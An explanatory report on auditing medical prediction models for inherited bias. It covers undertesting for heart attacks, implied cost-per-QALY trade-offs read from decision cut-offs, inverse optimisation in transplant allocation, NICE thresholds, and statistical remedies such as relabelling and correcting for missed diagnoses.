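Posting a kit years later cannot show whether someone was having a heart attack on the day of an emergency visit. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore needed another method for *Diagnosing Physician Error*, their study of 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015.

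The researchers define a heart attack as a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart. Doctors can look for one by passing a thin tube into the arteries and taking X-rays, or they can first monitor the heart while the patient exercises. Doctors did one or both of these tests after only 2.9% of visits. The researchers counted a test as positive if the patient then had a procedure to open or bypass a blockage, as about one in seven tested patients did.

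They trained a model on tested patients to predict this result from 16,405 facts known when the patient arrived, then used it on patients they had kept out of the training data. Because the model could be wrong when it disagreed with a doctor, they used it to pick out groups of patients whom doctors might have misjudged, and then checked what happened to those patients.

### Tests with little benefit

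The results were on record for tested patients. The researchers estimated how many years of life the treatments would add and divided the cost of testing and treatment by that number.

| Tested patients | Cost per year of life gained |
|---|---|
| All | $89,714 |
| Lowest-risk fifth | $1,352,466 |
| Highest-risk fifth | $46,017 |

The range is very large, although the average looks acceptable. If a year of life is worth $150,000, the hospital could have dropped 62% of its tests. Some of these tests found blockages, but as a group they cost about $265,000 per year of life gained. A hospital that valued a year of life more highly would drop fewer of them. The calculation assumes that prompt treatment reduces the harm from a blockage by a quarter, but the researchers report similar results for a wide range of other values.

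People usually worry that some patients got too little care in the past decisions used to train a model. A model that copied the doctors here would also order many tests that did patients little good, and each test carries some risk.

### High-risk patients without a test

Doctors tested only 38% of the patients in the model's highest-risk group. That doesn't prove they were wrong, because they had information that the model lacked. If the model's predictions were right, testing the untested high-risk patients would have produced 2,738 positive results, about ten times as many as doctors had found. Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider this implausible. When they added heart tracings for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for every one of the highest-risk untested patients.

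An auditor who filled in the missing results with the model's predictions would therefore have greatly exaggerated the problem. The researchers instead counted how many untested patients died, developed dangerous heart rhythms or were found to have heart damage over the next 30 days. Clinical guidelines suggest considering a test when the risk of such events is about 2%. The rate among all untested patients was 1.1%, too low to justify testing everyone. But in the two highest risk bands, which held just under 1% of untested patients, it was 8.3%.

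The doctors had apparently overlooked the risk, rather than recognising it and judging these patients too frail for treatment. The researchers checked this by looking at patients who hadn't had a heart tracing, which doctors order at the slightest suspicion of a heart problem, whether or not the patient could have surgery. Among the highest-risk quarter of these patients, 4.3% had a serious event within 30 days, compared with 6.6% of high-risk patients without a troponin test.

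### Shifts that tested more

Later events show that these patients were in danger, but not that a test would have helped them. Testing some patients at random would give the best evidence of that. Mullainathan and Obermeyer instead used differences in the hospital's staffing. Some triage teams' patients were tested more often than others', and which team a patient met depended on when they arrived. After adjusting for the hour, the day and the time of year, the researchers found that patients on high-testing and low-testing shifts were broadly similar.

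Among the highest-risk patients, the death rate over the following year was about 2.5 percentage points lower for those who arrived on the highest-testing shifts than for those who arrived on the lowest, a reduction of roughly a third. Across all patients, those who arrived on high-testing shifts did no better on average, so an auditor who looked only at the average would conclude that the extra tests were a waste.

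This is strong evidence that some high-risk patients needed a test, but the benefit of testing may be smaller than it looks. In *Overuse and Underuse of Health Care*, Baicker and Obermeyer report that testing rates for high-risk patients ranged from 18.1% to 32.3%. If the figures refer to the same shifts, about one extra test in six prevented a death within a year, which would be remarkable for any test. A triage team that notices more heart attacks may also get those patients other treatment sooner. The researchers argue that better care in general would have helped low-risk patients too, but better care for heart patients in particular would not.

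It is also unclear how many patients went without tests they needed. The cautious estimate is that the hospital should have added tests equal to 15.6% of those it did, and the most generous estimate is 99.5%. An August 2021 version of the study gave a single estimate of 61%, which the later version replaced with this range. Baicker and Obermeyer combine the cautious figure with the 62% of tests that the hospital could drop, and conclude that the best policy would reduce testing by 46.8% overall.

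They don't recommend testing every high-risk patient. Doctors never tested more than about a third of these patients on any shift, so the data can't show what would happen at higher rates. A doctor may also have a good reason not to test, such as a bruise that explains the chest pain.

The researchers repeated part of the analysis on 4.4 million emergency visits by Medicare patients across the country. They judged 52.6% of tests to be of low value and estimated that the number of missed tests was at least 17.9% of the number done. These records had no heart tracings or laboratory results and couldn't be used to compare shifts, so they support the general pattern better than the exact numbers.

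The two errors also make it risky to choose one hospital as an example for the rest. Hospitals that test less avoid some wasteful tests, but they also miss more high-risk patients. If an insurer tried to save money by training a model on a low-testing hospital's decisions, the model would repeat both patterns. A project summary from NBER, an American economics research organisation, describes a planned randomised trial of the researchers' own model in emergency departments. The trial should show more directly whether better-targeted testing helps patients.

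### What an auditor needs

An auditor needs each patient's score, some measures of need that don't come from the score, and the patient's group. To judge the effect on care, they also need the cut-off score and a record of who got help. The developer's code is less important, because a hospital can use these records alone to check whether a commercial model underrates one group's needs, even if the company won't say how the model works.

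To find the cause of a bias, the auditor also needs to know which label the model was trained to predict and, ideally, to have the training data, so they can try other labels. Good records help. Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*, propose that each system keep a log of its data sources, model versions and individual predictions. They tried it on 1,000 artificial patients and could trace a gender difference they had built into the data. But their fairness check compared predictions with the recorded outcome, so a log like this would not reveal a badly chosen label unless someone added a separate measure of need.

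The number of patients also limits what an audit can find. A hospital with 30 older Black women above the cut-off can't reliably measure a modest gap for them, even if its graph for all Black patients is clear. Pooling records from several hospitals would help if they use the same model and measure need in similar ways.

### Audits from outside

Patients' groups, journalists and most researchers can't get the scores. They can still carry out the playbook's third step, because a developer's advertising or technical documents often reveal what the model predicts. If a company sells a "health risk" score and its manual says that the score forecasts spending, an outsider has good reason to ask for an audit. The playbook suggests that regulators also compare what a score is supposed to measure with what it predicts when they decide which models to investigate first.

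Outsiders can also train their own model on public records, using the same label as the company's model, and compare its scores with patients' health. The result would show that the label is risky, but not how large the bias is in the company's product, which may use other inputs and serve different patients. If the company lets people submit cases, outsiders can also run a swapped-identity test.

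Researchers who can get insurance claims could use them to study the decisions themselves, by checking whether patients who were refused a service later had more emergency admissions than similar patients who got it. As in the heart-attack study, they would have to rule out that the refused patients were different from the start. Even a convincing result would not show whether the model or the people using it caused the harm. To find that out, the researchers would also need the model's scores.

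## How can a hidden trade-off between cost and patients be measured, and when is it a fault?

An audit can show that a hospital turned away patients who needed care without showing what price the hospital put on their health. Researchers can work out that price from the cut-off if they know what the care costs and how much good it does. This implied trade-off is the exchange rate between cost and patient benefit that would make the hospital's decisions rational.

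### Reading a value from a cut-off

Suppose a referral costs *c* and gives a benefit *b* if the patient has the disease, and no benefit otherwise. For a patient with probability *p* of having the disease, the expected benefit is *p* × *b*. If *v* is the value of one unit of benefit, the referral is worth its cost when *p* × *b* × *v* is at least *c*. At the cut-off the two sides are equal, so

v = c / (p × b)

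Health economists usually measure benefit in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year of healthy life, and a year in a state of health that people rate half as good counts as 0.5.

Suppose a referral costs £500, finding a case of the disease gains half a QALY, and doctors refer patients whose risk is at least 5%. At that cut-off, the clinic refers 20 patients to find one case, so it spends £10,000 to gain half a year of healthy life. The implied value is 500 / (0.05 × 0.5), or £20,000 per QALY. If the clinic raises the cut-off to 10% in crowded weeks, the implied value falls to £10,000 per QALY.

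The clinic may care just as much about patients in crowded weeks, even though the implied value is half as large. When every appointment is taken, each referral also delays someone else. If that delay does harm worth another £500, the full cost is £1,000 and the implied value is £20,000 again. Raising the cut-off in a crowded week can therefore be sensible.

A problem arises when a developer trains a model on both kinds of week without including data on which were crowded. Suppose 60% of patients came in quiet weeks. Doctors referred everyone above 10%, nobody below 5% and 60% of the patients in between, so an accurate model of referrals gives the middle group a score of 0.6. A hospital that refers everyone who scores at least 0.5 will then apply the quiet-week rule all year. If only 40% of patients had come in quiet weeks, the score would be 0.4 and the hospital would apply the crowded-week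 rule all year.

A simpler model that fits a smooth curve might put the cut-off at 7%, which implies about £14,300 per QALY, a figure nobody chose. In quiet weeks the clinic would turn away patients with a 6% risk even though it had free appointments.

### Clot prevention at the Cleveland Clinic

Real treatments can also do harm. If *h* is the average harm to everyone who gets the treatment, the formula becomes

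v = c / (p × b − h)

Heparin injections prevent almost half of the dangerous blood clots that hospital patients can develop, but they cause some serious bleeding. Guidelines recommend the injections for patients at "high risk" without giving a number. *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?* (Mittman, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares several cut-offs, using records of 47,889 patients at ten hospitals and a survey of 214 physicians.

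| How the researchers set the cut-off | Risk of a clot | Patients at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit equals harm, ignoring cost | 0.3% | 100% |
| Treatment costs $100,000 per QALY | 1.0% | 30% |
| Half of patients got the injections | 1.25% | 26% |
| Physicians' answers in the survey | 5.4% | under 4% |

The first two rows can be used to estimate the cost per QALY that the other rows imply. If benefit rises in proportion to risk and the cost per patient stays the same, treating from a risk of 1.25% implies about $74,000 per QALY, and treating from 5.4% implies about $14,000. The true figures would be somewhat lower, because preventing a clot also saves money.

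Physicians probably don't hold either view. They gave the injections to 61% of patients, though fewer than 4% met the standard drawn from the physicians' own survey answers. They may have overestimated their patients' risk, or followed hospital quality targets, which Mittman and colleagues say have favoured the injections for decades.

The two lower rows are also less exact than they look. The 5.4% comes from the number of patients that physicians would treat to prevent one clot, but applying the paper's calculation to the median answer gives about 4.3%. The 1.25% is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 61%. If fewer than half of the patients below that risk received the injections, more than 90% of those above it must have received them, a much sharper jump than the researchers' smooth curve would normally produce.

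### Thrift or misjudged risk?

A cut-off that looks stingy may come from doctors who underestimate risk. Suppose a doctor refers patients whose risk seems to be at least *t*, but sees only a fraction *k* of the true risk. The cut-off that a researcher finds in the records is then

observed cut-off = t / k

Two doctors could make identical referrals, with an observed cut-off of 10%, while valuing a QALY differently. One judges risk correctly and refers patients whose risk is at least 10%, which implies £10,000 per QALY in the clinic example. The other means to refer from 5%, an intended value of £20,000 per QALY, but thinks every patient is half as likely to be ill as they really are.

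Misjudgment is common enough to take seriously. *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* cites a body of research showing that physicians estimate individual patients' risk inaccurately and that their decisions don't match the thresholds they believe they use.

The most direct way to separate the two explanations is to ask doctors to write down their estimate of the risk before they decide. If they write 5% for patients whose true risk is 10%, they have misjudged it. A hospital could also show an accurate estimate to some doctors, chosen at random. Those who had underestimated the risk should start referring more patients, while those who were saving money should refer as many as before.

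The Cleveland hospitals had something close to this. *What Constitutes High Risk for Venous Thromboembolism?*, an earlier version of the clot study, compared physicians who used a risk calculator when ordering with those who declined it. But the physicians chose whether to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

A cut-off that rises whenever the clinic is full also suggests rationing, although it may also rise because tired doctors judge risk less well. Later outcomes can help too, as they did in the heart-attack testing study.

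### Statin prescriptions at Stanford

*Learning decision thresholds for risk stratification models from aggregate clinician behavior* (Patel, Steinberg and colleagues, 2021) estimated a risk cut-off from doctors' prescriptions for statins, which lower cholesterol. The study used records from 2009 to 2013 for 4,705 Stanford patients with no history of diabetes or of disease caused by clogged arteries. A standard formula gave each patient's risk of developing the latter within ten years. Doctors prescribed a statin to 22.2% of the patients within 180 days of a cholesterol test.

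The researchers fitted a curve for the chance of a prescription at each level of risk:

P(statin) = logistic(β₁ × log(risk) + β₂)

The curve reached 50% at a risk of 23.0%, where doctors as a group were evenly split. It reached 22.2%, the overall prescription rate, at a risk of only 3.6%. Patel and colleagues offer both risks as reference points, but only the 23.0% figure has a meaning in decision theory. Using 3.6% in the implied-value formula would give an answer more than six times as high as using 23.0%.

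Even the first was not a rule that doctors followed. On the fitted curve, a patient with a 10% risk had roughly a 36% chance of a prescription, and half of the patients who got a statin had a risk of 6.1% or less. Doctors and patients were evidently considering other factors, or weighing risk differently from one another.

As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis on 23,291 patients from after 2013, when the risk formula and new guidelines came out. The 50% point was 23.7%, almost unchanged. This suggests that the method gives stable results and that the new formula changed prescribing very little. The 50% point is close to the 20% that guidelines use for "high risk", but that doesn't show that doctors were balancing the same costs and benefits as the people who wrote the guidelines.

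Patel and colleagues suggest using the method to look for different standards of care between groups, but warn that a miscalibrated risk formula can make equal standards look different. Suppose doctors treat everyone whose true risk is at least 10%, but the formula estimates group B's risk at half its true value. Group B's cut-off will appear to be 5%, as if doctors were favouring that group. An auditor therefore has to check first that the formula is calibrated for each group. Patel and colleagues also warn that a hospital that adopts a learned cut-off could make past bias official policy.

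### Priorities in liver transplants and intensive care

Inverse optimisation works backwards from recorded decisions to find a goal that would make them the best choices, or nearly the best. Inverse reinforcement learning does this for a series of decisions, such as a patient's treatment over several days. The main difficulty, as Dong (2026) points out in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, is that "many objectives can rationalize the same behavior."

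In *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022) studied how the United States allocated donated livers in 2019, using records of 4,070 patients and 3,942 livers. They counted each transplant as a preference for the recipient over everyone else waiting, which gave about 2.45 million comparisons. They estimated each patient's need from how soon the patient would die without a transplant, and the benefit from how many days of life the liver would add.

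They first fitted a single score:

score = 0.0086 × benefit + 0.0137 × need

On this account, one day of need counts as much as 1.6 days of benefit, and a large enough benefit can outweigh any need. The researchers then fitted two scores in order of priority, with the second used only when the first was nearly tied. The first score depended almost entirely on need and the second almost entirely on benefit. A difference in need of more than about 65 days decided the comparison, whatever the benefit.

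The two accounts can lead to different choices about who should get a liver. Suppose patient A would die 100 days sooner than patient B without a transplant, but B would gain 200 more days from a transplant than A would. B ranks higher under the single score, and A ranks higher under the ordered scores.

The written rules support the ordered version. Officials offered livers according to how sick patients were, without considering benefit, and doctors could then turn down an offer and wait for a better match. Most hospitals couldn't make this check because they have no written rule to compare with. The analysis included only need and benefit, so the recovered weights could partly reflect other factors, such as how far a liver had to travel.

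Matching past decisions closely is not enough to identify the right goal. The review *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an attempt to recover doctors' priorities when taking patients off ventilators. The policy based on the recovered priorities matched doctors' ventilator decisions 99.6% of the time, but another policy in the comparison matched them 99.7%.

These methods also assume that the decisions were nearly optimal. *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* (2024) warns that poor decisions in the data lead to wrong conclusions about what doctors value. Its method estimates the priorities that most doctors seem to share, removes decisions that depart from them, and then estimates the priorities again. Judged by the recovered priorities, this improved treatment for all patients with low blood pressure, but the results for patients with sepsis were uneven.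 If most doctors undertreat a group, however, the method may discard the decisions of the few who treat that group properly.

Kitaoka (2026), in *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, notes that existing methods learn "compromise weights" from decisions that weren't optimal, much as the clinic's model blended its quiet and crowded weeks. Kitaoka instead looks for weights that would have led to better decisions on every measure at once, which for the clinic would mean finding more cases at lower cost. This can correct waste, but once a clinic has no waste left, someone still has to choose between saving money and improving patients' health.

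### The values behind a Mexican aid programme

The implied-value formula should use the correct benefit for each group. Suppose finding the disease gives a patient in group B a quarter of a QALY and any other patient half a QALY. A 5% cut-off then implies £40,000 per QALY for group B and £20,000 for everyone else, so a clinic that used one cut-off for all patients would in effect favour group B.

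Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, developed a method to separate two reasons for putting someone first: that the person will gain more, or that the policy favours them. They applied it to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor households about $20 a month on average. Officials ranked households by a poverty score. They randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to start in 1998 and the rest to start in 2000, so researchers could measure the effects of the payments.

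In the first step, the researchers compared the two sets of villages to estimate how much each type of household gained. In the second, they looked for the weights that best explained the ranking of 7,767 households:

value of paying a household = w × (1 + β₁ × gain in spending + β₂ × change in children's sick days + β₃ × change in missed school days)

Here *w* is how much the policy favours that type of household, the 1 stands for the value of the payment itself, and each β is the weight on one outcome.

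The ranking strongly favoured indigenous households, but these households also gained more from the payments. After accounting for this, the policy gave them about a sixth less weight than similar non-indigenous households. It is uncertain whether their weight was actually lower, because it came out slightly higher when the researchers used only who was eligible instead of the full ranking. Either way, the policy favoured indigenous households much less than the ranking suggests.

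Under the priorities implied by the policy, about 55% of the programme's value came from making the payment at all, and about 45% from higher spending. Less than 1% came from children's health and schooling, although official documents gave both as aims. Officials may still have cared about them. Families chose how to use the money, so the low figure can mean that officials accepted families' choices.

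The researchers also surveyed 429 Mexican residents in 2023. The residents gave indigenous households a small positive weight and valued children's health more than the policy did. Most results held when the researchers changed the statistical method or the list of household characteristics.

The method needs some characteristics that affect how much a household gains but not how much officials care about that household. Björkegren and colleagues used characteristics such as the number of women aged 20 to 34 in the household. If officials favoured households for these characteristics, the estimates would be wrong. The estimates would also misrepresent officials' intentions if officials had been mistaken about who would gain, just as the clinic could misjudge risk. And few hospitals have a randomised trial that shows how much each type of patient benefits from a referral.

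### The case for open rationing

Weighing cost isn't wrong in itself. Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026), in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*, give the standard reason: a health system with limited money can adopt something new only by taking resources from something else. Economists call what the system gives up the opportunity cost.

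Suppose a health service spends £1 million on a drug that costs £50,000 per QALY, and the same money would have bought care at £20,000 per QALY. Patients who take the drug gain 20 years of healthy life, but other patients lose 50. Those other patients are easy to overlook because nobody knows who they are.

Ignoring cost can also mean treating many people for very little benefit. In the Cleveland study, treating everyone eligible instead of using a 0.9% cut-off would require giving injections to 1,035 more patients for each clot or serious bleed avoided.

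Some health systems publish the trade-off they use. NICE, which decides whether new medicines are good enough value for the National Health Service in England, has a standard range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. The range was £20,000 to £30,000 until April 2026, and the rise was the first in 20 years, according to OHE's *NICE’s new cost-effectiveness threshold*. NICE accepts £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for some treatments for ultra-rare diseases, and can also accept more than the standard range where a disease is very severe or involves large health inequalities.

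In the clinic example, the new range corresponds to a cut-off between about 2.9% and 4%. By that standard, a 5% cut-off is a little too strict and one of 10% is much too strict, unless crowding raises the real cost of a referral. The comparison is only a guide, because NICE's range applies to its appraisals of medicines and health technologies, not to referrals.

A published threshold can still be wrong. NICE says the new range is meant to support the life sciences industry and the wider economy, which is a different aim from getting the most health for the money. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues object to the political way the change was made. When ministers proposed taking the power to set the threshold, 40% of written responses raised concerns about political interference, according to the UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations*. NICE replies that an elected government should decide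 how much a tax-funded service spends.

Marshall (2026), in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*, reports an early estimate of the effects of higher thresholds from the drug industry's trade body. A count of people who gain new medicines leaves out anyone who loses other care because the money is spent on those medicines. Critics can make this argument because NICE publishes its threshold range.

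### Secrecy, disability and profit

A patient who scores just below a model's cut-off usually can't make this argument, because they may not know that the score exists or that it reflects a shortage of beds from years ago. In the nH Predict case, the court refused even the plaintiffs' lawyers access to the tool's data and source code.

A trade-off can be unfair even when it is public. The QALY gives less weight to a year lived in poor health, so extending the life of someone with a lasting disability counts for less than extending another person's life equally. Suppose a referral would give most patients 0.5 QALYs, but a disabled patient only 0.3 because each extra year counts for less. At £20,000 per QALY, the disabled patient would need a risk of at least 8.3% to qualify for a £500 referral, while others would need only 5%.

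NICE's quality ratings come from asking the general public to judge how good or bad various states of health would be. Many of those people have never lived with the conditions they are judging, and may think them worse than patients do. One defence of NICE is that it applies its range to a treatment for a whole group of patients and doesn't rank individuals, but a model that scores patients one at a time can't be defended this way. A hospital could avoid part of the problem by counting years of life equally for everyone, but it would then give no credit to treatments that improve life without prolonging it.

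The opportunity-cost argument also depends on where the savings go. In a public service with a fixed budget, money that doctors save on one patient can pay for another's care. When an insurer refuses care, the savings may go to its shareholders. The insurer could answer that lower spending helps its members by keeping premiums down, but it would need to show that this happens. The same cut-off can therefore be defensible in one organisation and not in another.

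### Declared and unexamined trade-offs

If a clinic announces that it will refer only patients with a risk of at least 10% while it is full, managers can drop the rule when the queue clears. A model that learned the same rule from old referrals keeps applying it even then. The reason for the rule no longer exists, because patients go without care and nobody else gains.

A trade-off can be reasonable or cruel whether it is left unexamined or openly declared. Leaving it unexamined is a fault because nobody responsible for patients has decided that it is acceptable, and nobody is likely to notice when it stops being acceptable. A developer's choice of cut-off can have the same fault. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* points out that choosing the cut-off that classifies the most patients correctly treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. For most serious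 diseases, few doctors would agree that they are.

Researchers can also measure a trade-off by asking people about it directly instead of inferring it from past decisions. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) did this for heart transplants in the United States in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*. Each participant answered about 40 questions by choosing between two sets of results for the whole system, including deaths on the waiting list, outcomes after transplants and fairness. The researchers turned the answers into weights and looked for the allocation policy that scored best under them.

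The researchers compared each policy's score with the best score achievable with hindsight. The current policy achieved 66% of that score and the new one 95%. This comparison favours the new policy because the researchers designed it to satisfy the participants' weights and then used those weights to judge both policies. A different group of participants might choose different weights, which could change the best policy.

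## How can an inherited priority be removed, and what does the law require?

Someone who finds an inherited priority in a model can change the label, the inputs, the training method, the finished model or the way staff use it. Each remedy needs something the hospital may not have.

| What changes | Remedy | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Retrain on a closer measure of need | A recorded measure that depends little on access to care |
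| Label | Test some patients at random | A safe test and patients' consent |
| Inputs | Drop an input | Knowledge of how that input relates to the true outcome |
| Training method | Estimate the missing test results | Records of whom doctors tested and what they saw |
| Training method | Correct for missed diagnoses | An outside estimate of how many each group has |
| Finished model | Edit it by hand | A readable model and the right value to put in |
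| Finished model | State the trade-off openly | Agreement on what the trade-off should be |
| Use | Suspend the model | A better way of making the decision |

In their playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues recommend first looking for a better label. If that fails, they suggest considering collecting new data, and if that fails too, suspending the model.

### A better label

When an auditor shows that a model is biased, the measure of need that revealed the bias is usually a better label than the old one. In the care-management study, training the model on a health label, or on one that combined health with cost, removed much of the bias. A hospital that changes its label will predict spending less accurately, but it can keep a separate cost model for its budget.

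The new label may have its own bias. Obermeyer and colleagues mention the option of predicting high blood sugar among patients who had the test, but this brings back selective labels, because doctors chose whom to test. The follow-up audit can also be misleading. If a hospital trains a model on diagnosed conditions and then checks its scores against the same diagnoses, the model can look fair even if doctors miss more illness in one group. Blood pressure or another measure that the model wasn't trained on gives a more independent check.

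If no recorded label is good enough, the hospital can test some patients at random. In the earlier worked example, doctors tested only the sickest-looking fifth of group B, whose true average risk was 13%. Suppose group B has 10,000 patients. Doctors test 2,000 of them and find 600 cases. The hospital then tests a random 400 of the other 8,000 and finds 35 cases. Each of the 400 stands for 20 untested patients, so the estimated risk is

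(600 + 35 × 20) / 10,000 = 13%

Random testing works even though doctors relied on signs that they didn't record, which the statistical corrections described below can't handle. But it finds only one case in about 11 tests, compared with three in ten for the doctors' own tests. With so few cases, chance could easily move the estimate anywhere between 11% and 15%. The method also assumes that patients who agree to a test resemble those who refuse. It suits a blood test much better than a test that involves inserting a tube into the arteries of the heart.

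### When to drop an input

Obermeyer and colleagues advise developers to worry more about the label than the inputs, since a model trained on a biased label will be biased whatever its inputs. That is mostly right, but inputs can make the bias worse. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) worked out when a model trained on a proxy predicts the true outcome better without one of its inputs.

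One example is predicting whether someone who has been arrested will commit another crime. The true outcome *Y* is a new crime, but the records show only the proxy *Y′*, a new arrest. The other inputs *X* are the person's age and past arrests, and the input in question, *Z*, is how heavily police patrol the area.

In an invented example, two people have four past arrests each. Police make an arrest for 40% of offences in the first person's area and 20% in the second's, so the first has probably committed about 10 offences and the second about 20. Past behaviour predicts future behaviour only in part, so suppose the first goes on to commit three more offences and the second four. The first will then have 1.2 new arrests on average and the second 0.8. A model that knows the area will correctly predict more arrests for the first person, even though the second commits more offences.

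The rule is to drop *Z* if, among people with the same *X*, it is linked to the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions, or has no link to the true outcome. In the example, heavier policing goes with more arrests but less crime. The rule assumes that the score rises or falls in a straight line with *Z* and that accuracy is measured by the average squared error.

The theorem behind it is more general:

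extra error from including Z = D − 2C

*D*, which is never negative, is how much *Z* improves the prediction of the proxy. *C* is the average covariance between the fuller model's score and the true outcome among people with the same *X*, so it is positive if the two tend to rise together. Opposite signs make *C* negative, so including *Z* must add error.

The formula also implies that an input can do harm even when its links with the true outcome and the proxy have the same sign. In the straight-line case, *Z* is worth including only if its link with the true outcome is more than half as strong as its link with the proxy. For instance, if living in a heavily policed area raises the chance of a new arrest by ten percentage points, it would have to raise the chance of a new crime by more than five points to be worth including.

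Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried this on 25,918 felony cases from a large American county. The arrests were real, but the researchers simulated future offending under a range of assumptions because nobody knows who committed crimes without being caught. Leaving out the area improved the model if people from heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record. Including it helped if those people were clearly more likely to reoffend. Arrest records can't show which is true, but a small sample with the true outcome can, and the researchers recommend collecting one even if it is too small to train a model.

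They also went back to the care-management problem, using the artificial data set that the 2019 team had released. They kept future cost as the label and compared a model with 150 inputs to one with 128, which used current health but not past spending or demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions. It also selected more Black patients. A hospital that can't change its label may therefore be able to improve its selection just by deleting inputs.

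Deleting the wrong input causes harm. *Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) considers a model that decides whom to screen for diabetes, whose risk differs between ethnic groups. Without race and ethnicity as inputs, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would have one that wasn't worth its cost. Leaving out a relevant fact can also make a model use group membership in its place, as Isley and colleagues showed with job and university applications.

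### Correcting for undertesting

When developers count untested patients as healthy, they can try to estimate the missing results during training. Expectation-maximisation is a standard way to do this. It alternates between guessing the missing values and refitting the model to the guesses. Chang and Wiens adapted it to cases where doctors test one group less than another:

1. Train a risk model on tested patients only.
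2. Train another model to estimate *t*, the chance that doctors test a patient with these facts and from this group.
3. Keep the real result for each tested patient, and give each untested patient the risk model's own estimate, such as 0.3, in place of the 0 in the records. Call this label *Q*.
4. Refit the risk model to the new labels, with a penalty that takes account of *t*.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the scores stop changing.

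In step 4, the fitting procedure looks for the scores *s* that minimise

Σ [ L(Q, s) + Q × L(recorded label, s × t) ]

where L is a standard penalty that grows as a score moves away from a label. The first part keeps the score close to *Q*. The second reflects how the records arise, since a patient gets a 1 only by having the disease and also being tested. For an untested patient, whose recorded label is 0, this part pushes the score down, and it pushes harder if doctors usually test such patients.

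For example, two untested patients might both have an estimate of 0.3. If the model could set each score separately, one round would lower the score to about 0.24 for the patient with a 90% chance of being tested, but only to 0.29 for the patient with a 20% chance. This counteracts the original bias, which inflates scores where testing is common. The scores don't keep sinking each round because the data still includes real results from tested patients with similar records.

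Chang and Wiens tested the method on 5,301 hospital patients, predicting who would develop sepsis within eight hours. About 90% of the patients had received a blood culture, so the researchers treated the recorded outcomes as true. They hid some of those outcomes using invented testing rules that favoured one racial group. In the main comparison, their method reached a median AUC of 0.620, compared with 0.633 for a model trained on the true outcomes and 0.593 for the best of the other corrections.

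The results for fairness were less clear. The researchers measured how differently the model ranked patients in the two groups, with 0 meaning no difference. Their method scored 0.105, and three alternatives did better, at 0.070 to 0.088. But one of those three had an AUC of 0.342, which is worse than guessing.

In a test on artificial data, the corrected model had a median AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.815 for a model trained only on tested patients and 0.657 for one that counted untested patients as healthy. But its largest gap between groups was 0.060, smaller than the tested-only model's 0.083. Training only on tested patients is enough when doctors test most patients, but none of the methods reduces the bias much when doctors test very few.

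The sepsis result shows that the method can recover most of the accuracy lost to a simulated bias, but not that it works on a real one. Even the model with perfect labels was a weak predictor. The researchers also wrote the testing rules themselves, so they knew that their main assumptions roughly held: that the recorded facts contain everything doctors use to judge risk, and that two patients with the same facts have the same risk whatever their group. If doctors pick out the sickest-looking patients by signs that nobody records, the model in step 1 starts with scores that are too high, and later rounds lack the information to correct them. The final scores are also better for ranking patients than for stating a risk, because the formula counts each tested patient with the disease twice.

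### Using what is known about missed diagnoses

Outside research sometimes shows how often doctors miss a disease. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) uses an estimate that 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of insured Americans with diabetes.

The simplest form of the correction divides each group's diagnosis rate by the share of cases that doctors find. Suppose 8.4% of insured people and 7.1% of uninsured people with similar health have a diagnosis, and doctors find 84% of cases among the insured and 71% among the uninsured. The corrected rate is 10% for both groups (8.4 / 0.84 and 7.1 / 0.71), so they are equally at risk. The actual method gives each person a hidden level of severity and assumes that an uninsured person has to be sicker to get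 a diagnosis.

Mikhaeil and colleagues trained models on diagnoses in a national health survey and checked them against the survey's blood tests. An ordinary model underestimated everyone's risk. Including insurance status as an input worsened the underestimate for the uninsured, so leaving it out helped, consistent with the rule for dropping inputs. The corrected model did better than either version, and its predictions closely matched those of a model trained on the blood tests.

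The method needs no new tests, but it depends entirely on the outside estimate. If doctors in some town actually miss 40% of diabetes in uninsured people, the true risk in the example is 7.1 / 0.6, or 11.8%, and the correction is too small. A developer can't detect this error from diagnosis records alone, but can at least repeat the calculation with a range of estimates to see how much the answer changes. The method also has to use information about who belongs to the disadvantaged group, and Mikhaeil and colleagues warn that this may break anti-discrimination law if the group is legally protected.

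### Editing a finished model

If doctors can read a model, they can change the parts that make no medical sense, such as the pneumonia model's low risk for patients with asthma. In that case a readable model was almost as accurate, but correcting it is difficult. Setting the weight on asthma to zero would raise the predicted risk only to about 11%, the average for all patients. That is still less than half the 25% risk that patients with asthma faced at home in the earlier invented example. Someone would have to know the right number from a source outside the data.

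An edited model will also look less accurate on old records, in which patients with asthma did survive. Retraining without asthma as an input may not help either, because the model could learn the same pattern from asthma drugs. And someone has to notice a distortion before anyone can edit it.

Developers can also write the trade-off down explicitly instead of having the model learn it. The model then predicts only the risk, and the clinic uses costs and benefits to calculate the cut-off separately, as in the earlier referral example. A manager can raise the cut-off when the clinic is crowded and lower it when the queue clears.

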